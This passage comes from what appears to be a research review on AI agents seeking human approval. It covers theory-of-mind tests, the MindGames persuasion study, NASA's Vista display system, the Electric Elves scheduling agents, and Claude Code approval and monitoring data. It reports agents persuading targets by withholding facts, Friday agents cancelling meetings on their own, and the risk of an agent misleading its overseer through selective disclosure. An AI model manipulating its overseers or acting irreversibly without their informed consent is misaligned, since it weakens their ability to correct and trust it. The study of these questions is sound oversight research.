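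For *RecQuest* (2025), Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog collected conversations in which people used a chatbot to find a product that suited a short story, such as a camera for photographing distant birds. Participants also rated their own knowledge and took a technical test, so the researchers could compare both measures with how well participants did at the task. The researchers describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which a system needs to know a user's level to choose suitable questions, but needs suitable questions to find out that level.

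Even an accurate estimate of the manager's expertise, like a record of her skills and past work, would not show whether she has heard about the backup warnings.

### A working model of the person or a learned pattern

Researchers disagree about whether a model that does well on these tests represents what another person believes and reasons from it, or has learned from its training text how such stories usually end. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass a standard false-belief task.

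Some evidence for the first view comes from work by Zhu and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models processing false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. This shows that the models had the information, but not that they would use it when they acted. The results of SimpleToM and Zhang's experiment suggest that many models don't use such information.

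Model size also seems to matter. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what characters in stories knew, but the statistics of language did not fully explain how people respond to the same stories. People may therefore rely partly on something that models do not learn from text alone.

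Sceptics point out that a model's performance can change when only the setting of a problem changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same problems in two forms, one about containers and one about films. GPT-4o's predictions resembled those of a human-like model in both, but noticeably less in the film version. Someone reasoning from a person's beliefs and wishes should give matching answers in both versions.

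The tests may also be easier than they look. You et al. examined 120 questions from an earlier test that appeared to need four layers of belief, and found that only three required a separate event for each layer. In many of the rest, several characters had seen the same event, so one fact settled several layers. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) raised scores substantially by letting software track the events in each story. It argues that a test that such software can solve may measure careful reading more than reasoning about beliefs.

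Careful reading would already help an agent seeking approval. The agent doesn't need a deep theory of the manager's mind to notice that nobody has sent her the log. Relying on a learned pattern becomes risky when her case differs from familiar ones, for example if she was copied into an email about the warnings but was on holiday that week.

### Finding the fact that would change a choice

An agent must also decide what to tell the manager. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters into and out of rooms. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. People's results varied less from one setting to another. GPT-5 could control what the characters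 saw, and they acted only when it directed them, whereas the manager may learn things from elsewhere.

Moore and colleagues came closer to the manager's problem with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, while the target is missing four. The target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Learning two particular facts would lead the target to choose the one the persuader wants, but learning everything would lead the target to a third proposal. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts the target lacks, what the target cares about and how revealing each fact would affect the choice.

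In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the rest, the persuader had to ask or infer it. The first experiment used software as the target. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal by its assigned preferences. In the second, people played the target with assigned preferences, and in the third they used their own. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025:

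| Target | Persuader | Success with the target's knowledge and values hidden | Success with them visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Software | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |

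The first experiment had about 200 games in each condition. When o3 could see the software's knowledge and values, it was good at choosing facts that would change the software's choice. When o3 had to find out this information itself, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts.

o3 didn't need to be so precise to persuade people. In the second experiment, when the target's knowledge and values were hidden, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions a game but still persuaded half the targets. The same disclosures would have persuaded the software in only 2 per cent of those games. People sometimes volunteered what they wanted to know, and some chose the persuader's proposal when it was just as good for them. An agent could therefore be very good at getting the manager's approval without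 knowing what she has and hasn't read.

Moore and colleagues found no evidence that o3 planned using a causal understanding of the target's mind. They acknowledge that it might instead have had trouble planning over several steps, keeping track of what it had learned, or dealing with an unhelpful partner. The samples with human targets were small, with as few as 18 games in one condition, and newer models may do better.

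The game also rewards persuaders for withholding facts, whereas the manager's agent should help her choose well. An honest agent in MindGames could disclose all nine facts, but the database agent's log is too long to disclose in full.

Even a complete list of what someone knows and values might not be enough to predict their choice. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, did not match the target's preferences and information. That removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. Some of these people may have misread the task, and in the third experiment the survey may have measured their preferences badly. But an agent that assumed every target would choose logically would have been wrong about the first choice in more than half of the games across the two experiments.

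No published test appears to measure whether a model can predict, for a real overseer and a real decision, if a fact she lacks would change her choice. The third MindGames experiment comes closest, but it used invented proposals and scored persuasion instead of prediction. Researchers could have a model make its prediction, ask the overseer for her decision, then show her the fact and ask again before anything irreversible happens. They would need to include facts that make no difference, so that a model couldn't score well by predicting a change every time. Because people may stick to a first answer to appear consistent, researchers would also need to ask some overseers only once, after showing them the fact.

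## Systems in use, from mission control displays to approval requests

As early as the 1990s, researchers working with NASA were calculating whether an extra fact would change someone's decision. They used hand-built models for a single job. Coding agents that ask for approval today mostly follow simpler rules.

### Choosing what flight engineers see

Flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If a problem appeared while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to another engine. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and halting too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Their main screen was crowded with sensor readings, and they could call up more on other screens.

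The Vista project, which began in 1991, developed software to help engineers respond to faults in the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) describes how it worked. Vista had a probabilistic model of the engines that included the ways their sensors could fail. It used the Shuttle's readings to estimate how likely each fault was and to rank the possible actions by expected value. The version that entered service in 1993 showed engineers these rankings whenever the chance of a fault passed a small threshold.

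Horvitz and Barry also worked out how software could choose which readings to show. Their *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI) compares the action an engineer would take after seeing only the readings already on the screen with the action the engineer would take after seeing one more. The software estimates the value of both actions using all the readings it has. If the extra reading would not change the engineer's action, its EVRI is zero.

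Suppose a screen shows the pressure falling in a fuel tank, and an expert who sees only this puts the chance of a leak at 40 per cent. Finishing the burn is worth 100 if there is no leak and −400 if there is, while halting is worth 20 either way. Finishing therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −100, so the expert halts. But a chart of earlier readings shows the pressure bouncing up and down in a way that no leak could cause, so the sensor has probably failed. With the chart, the chance of a leak drops to 2 per cent and finishing has an expected value of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = 90. Showing the chart is therefore worth 90 − 20 = 70. If the time spent reading it lowered the value of finishing to 80, showing it would be worth 60.

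EVRI can also be negative, even for an engineer who reasons perfectly. Suppose the screen showed neither the pressure nor the chart, and the engineer planned to finish the burn. Revealing only the falling pressure would make the engineer halt, which loses 70. Howard's rule that free information never hurts applies to the decision-maker's own beliefs. But Vista's software could see the rest of the evidence, so it could tell when a single reading would mislead the engineer. An agent that picks a few lines out of a long log could mislead a manager in the same way.

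EVRI assumes that the engineer knows only what is on the screen and draws the same conclusions from it as the software would. For less expert users, Horvitz and Barry defined the *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI), which uses a prediction of what the user will do. The software still uses the fuller model to evaluate that action. Suppose a trainee does not know what a bouncing reading means, and the chart raises the chance that she finishes the burn only from 10 to 30 per cent. The chart is then worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 to her, before accounting for her reading time.

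To make such predictions, Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight engineers to model how trainees at different stages understood the engines. The trainers liked to start with the full model and remove the distinctions and connections a trainee would not know. The resulting model estimated the probability a trainee would assign to each fault after seeing certain readings. Horvitz and Barry then assumed either that trainees would choose the action that looked best to them, or that they would be more likely to choose an action the better it looked.

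This is close to judging whether a person knows enough, but Horvitz and Barry thought it more suitable for training than for real flights. Only experts made decisions during flights, and building models of less expert users took extra work. A prototype of the next version, Vista-III, used EVRI to highlight critical readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry say that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but report no measurements of whether engineers made better decisions.

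The trainee models also covered a person's general understanding of the engines, but not what they had heard that day. Horvitz and Barry noted that EVDI could be extended to include uncertainty about what users already knew or had learned from other sources. They also wanted future systems to recognise when a person was likely to have deeper insights than the software. The database agent would need both abilities to allow for the administrator's phone call. Its job would also be harder than Vista's, because NASA's experts could list the relevant sensors, faults and actions in advance.

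### Deciding when to interrupt busy people

Electric Elves was a system for determining when an agent should leave a decision to someone who might not answer. Ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used it between June and December 2000. Each had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday often could not determine whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user was more likely to know, but might take an hour to reply to a question sent to a handheld device.

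An early version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes what went wrong. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

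The researchers replaced the learned rules with a calculation that compared whole plans, such as asking the user, waiting a while and then taking the decision back. The value of a plan depended on:

- how good the user's decision and Friday's decision would be
- how likely the user was to reply by a given time
- how much the wait would inconvenience everyone else
- how disruptive it would be to delay the meeting to gain time.

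Suppose the user's decision is worth 50, Friday's is worth 15, and a five-minute wait lowers the value of either by 5. If the user is at her desk and has a 60 per cent chance of replying within that time, asking her first is worth about 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 10 = 31, which is more than 15, so Friday should ask. If she is out of the building and the chance is only 10 per cent, asking is worth 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, so Friday should decide at once.

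Scerri and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation for a small meeting with the user in her office. The value was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked her first but eventually took the decision back, and −277 if it asked and waited for as long as it took. The last value was so low because they assumed that the harm from waiting grew exponentially.

In tests that varied how disruptive it was to reschedule a meeting, Friday asked its user most often when the disruption was moderate. Friday could reschedule unnecessarily without much harm if doing so caused little trouble, and could be confident in leaving the meeting where it was if moving it caused a lot. Higher stakes therefore did not always make it more useful to ask.

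Friday assumed any reply would be correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, it assumed she would arrive on time for the rescheduled meeting. This was reasonable because a person is usually a better source on her own plans than a location tracker. The general formula allowed the quality of a person's decision to change as that person learned more, but in their calculations for Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues gave each kind of decision a fixed quality.

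Users could override the calculation by forbidding Friday to act alone in certain situations. A user might do this for meetings that began while she was in her office, because she knew she would always answer then. Scerri and colleagues added these rules because people may know more about their own abilities than a designer does. The rules would not have helped the database manager, who did not know she was missing something.

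Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that after the change, Friday never repeated its earlier serious mistakes, though it sometimes asked a few minutes too soon. Some people adapted by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Mistakes were easy to notice because everyone found out within minutes whether a user had turned up, but the company might not find out for months whether its old orders were in the backup.

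### How people answer approval requests

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before writing to any file or running any terminal command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A rule like this depends only on the type of action, so everyone receives the same request, whatever they know about the file.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software developers respond to approval requests. They interviewed 18 people who used coding agents, then surveyed 115 others about the findings. Almost half of the interviewees described having only a partial understanding of what their agents did, or none. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood their agents, but 63 per cent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it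 claimed. Salerno and colleagues caution that people tend to overestimate their own understanding.

The survey's questions about permissions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed such requests or weren't sure whether they had:

| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Reading requests carefully | 48% |
| Skimming requests | 34% |
| Checking which file the request names | 32% |
| Approving by default | 21% |
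| Taking more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 77% |
| Taking more care when a request is unexpected | 64% |
| Having become less careful over time | 34% |

People based their decisions on how much the agent could access, how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task and how familiar the agent was. Nearly all respondents were more willing to let an agent read something than change it. About 81 per cent were more likely to agree if the access had clear limits, and 57 per cent if they trusted the tool because of experience or reputation. These are sensible shortcuts for someone who cannot see everything the agent is doing, and a person can judge these factors from the request.

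The database manager could use all these shortcuts and still approve the deletion. The request concerns one table, it fits her instruction to cut storage costs, and she may have used the agent for months without trouble. She might take more care because the request is for a deletion, as many respondents did, but a closer reading of it would not tell her about the log. One interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. The manager is also relying on a backup, which is why her false belief about it matters so much.

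Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether an action can be undone and how. This could help the manager, but only if the agent has checked that the backup is complete. Otherwise, the label "recoverable from backup" would make her more confident in her mistake.

They also warn developers not to assume that someone who keeps approving a type of request wants the agent to stop asking. One interviewee reported no longer caring after seeing many similar requests, and another described approving requests without much thought while rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues cite a system by Wu and colleagues that predicts people's permission decisions partly from their earlier ones. If those earlier decisions came from habit or haste, such a system could learn to repeat them.

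Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. They instead want the person in charge to state in advance what the agent may do and when it must ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules. This would give the manager time to find out what matters, but she would still have to think of the backup.

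Some evidence suggests that people find such rules hard to write. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was at work. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

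### What approval rates reveal

Salerno and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, but developers can observe what users do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

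An approval rate cannot show how many users are in that position. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which an informed and attentive person would approve. Suppose ten requests in every thousand are dangerous. If one person refused all ten and another refused only one, but they treated the other requests alike, their approval rates would differ by less than one percentage point. A refusal is also ambiguous, because people may refuse a harmless command they do not understand.

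Testing whether users notice danger requires giving them requests whose correct answer is known. Anthropic ran such a test, according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

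These figures are a serious warning about routine approvals, but they do not show why the testers failed. The decline over a session fits the idea that people tire or stop reading. But testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue from earlier requests cannot be the main reason. They may have lacked the skill to recognise the danger or never read the requests closely, or the requests may not have contained the information they needed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence.

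A further experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could attach the missing evidence to a random half of the dangerous requests and see whether people blocked more of those than of the rest. If they did, lack of information was part of the problem. If not, researchers would need to check whether people had read and understood the evidence.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they have changed their minds about what they want. The difference between 39 and 3 per cent therefore does not measure how much more people know when they judge a plan.

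Some people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises Anthropic's research, reports that the use of automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among new users to more than 40 per cent among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong.

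Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People still using it after 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up early. An interruption shows that the user reacted to something, but the figures omit problems that nobody noticed.

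In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude makes the permission decisions for the user while other safeguards monitor its actions. Anthropic says the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in letting it run longer, so independent tests would be valuable. Still, if people block only about one dangerous command in seven, asking them about every command is a weak safeguard.

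The comparison with manual review is most informative about dangers visible in the command or its surroundings. The manager's case also depends on what the orders are worth to her company. Without that information, a classifier could block a deletion she had good reasons to approve, or allow one she would have refused.

### When more requests make a system less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a system could become less safe by asking its overseer more often. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system asked a person about every action that reached a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold meant asking more often.

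If the person never makes a mistake, it is best to ask about almost everything. Turan treated letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as asking about a safe one, and the language model was not good enough at telling them apart. The result changes when each request tires the reviewer. In the simulation, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

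Here *n* is the number of requests the reviewer has received and *C* is the number they can handle before they begin to tire. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to 70 per cent by the 40th request and 20 per cent by the 65th, and remains at 20 per cent after that.

As the system asks more often, it lets fewer dangerous actions through by itself, but the reviewer misses more of them. The best rate of asking lies between the extremes:

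| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real manager can take a break. The labels are also one person's opinion. When Turan had a language model label the actions as three kinds of reviewer, the most cautious called 45 actions safe and the most pragmatic called 87 safe. The exact percentages therefore matter much less than the general point that reviewers who spend attention on harmless requests have less left for dangerous ones.

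The simulation models how tired the reviewer is but not what the reviewer knows. A fresh reviewer always catches the danger, whereas Hyrax reports a rate of only 17 per cent for testers early in a session. Turan acknowledges that real people also make mistakes when they are fresh. In this model, the database manager would always refuse a dangerous deletion if the agent asked her first thing in the morning, but in the original example she would approve it at any hour because she believes that the backup is complete.

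Asking less often might still help her, because a manager with five requests a day has more time to look at a log than one with 40. But the extra time won't help if she sees no reason to look, so the agent would also have to send her the warnings.

Turan suggests that a later system could direct a person's limited attention to the requests where review is expected to help most, instead of those with the highest risk scores. That would be closer to choosing reviews by their value of information. To predict how much a review would help, the system would need an estimate of how likely this reviewer is to notice the problem, which depends on what the reviewer already knows and what the request contains.

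### Scheduling questions for one person

Wang and colleagues model limited attention differently, with several agents competing for one person's time to answer questions. An agent that is missing a fact can ask the person, search old records or continue with work that does not depend on that fact. Asking and searching both use resources.

The model gives a precise account of when to stop searching. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

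*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

If *p* and *α* are both one half, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to about 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point it is better to ask the person than to search again.

An agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask sooner, since it can do that work while waiting for a reply. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In the simulations, Wang and colleagues' scheduling policy kept the average total cost within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible.

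The model does not account for fatigue, though. The person is equally likely to be available in every period, however many questions have already arrived. The model also assumes every answer is correct, which suits a purchasing manager stating her own requirements but not a manager judging whether a backup is complete.

Giving each answer a fixed chance of being wrong would lower the model's estimate of how valuable questions are in general, but it wouldn't capture how that chance changes during the day. Suppose the manager is free at nine and the administrator sends her the backup report at ten. An agent that schedules questions using only her availability and the harm from delay could ask her at nine. Waiting an hour would be better if deleting the table isn't urgent, but the agent could plan this only if it knew that the report was coming and that she would read it.
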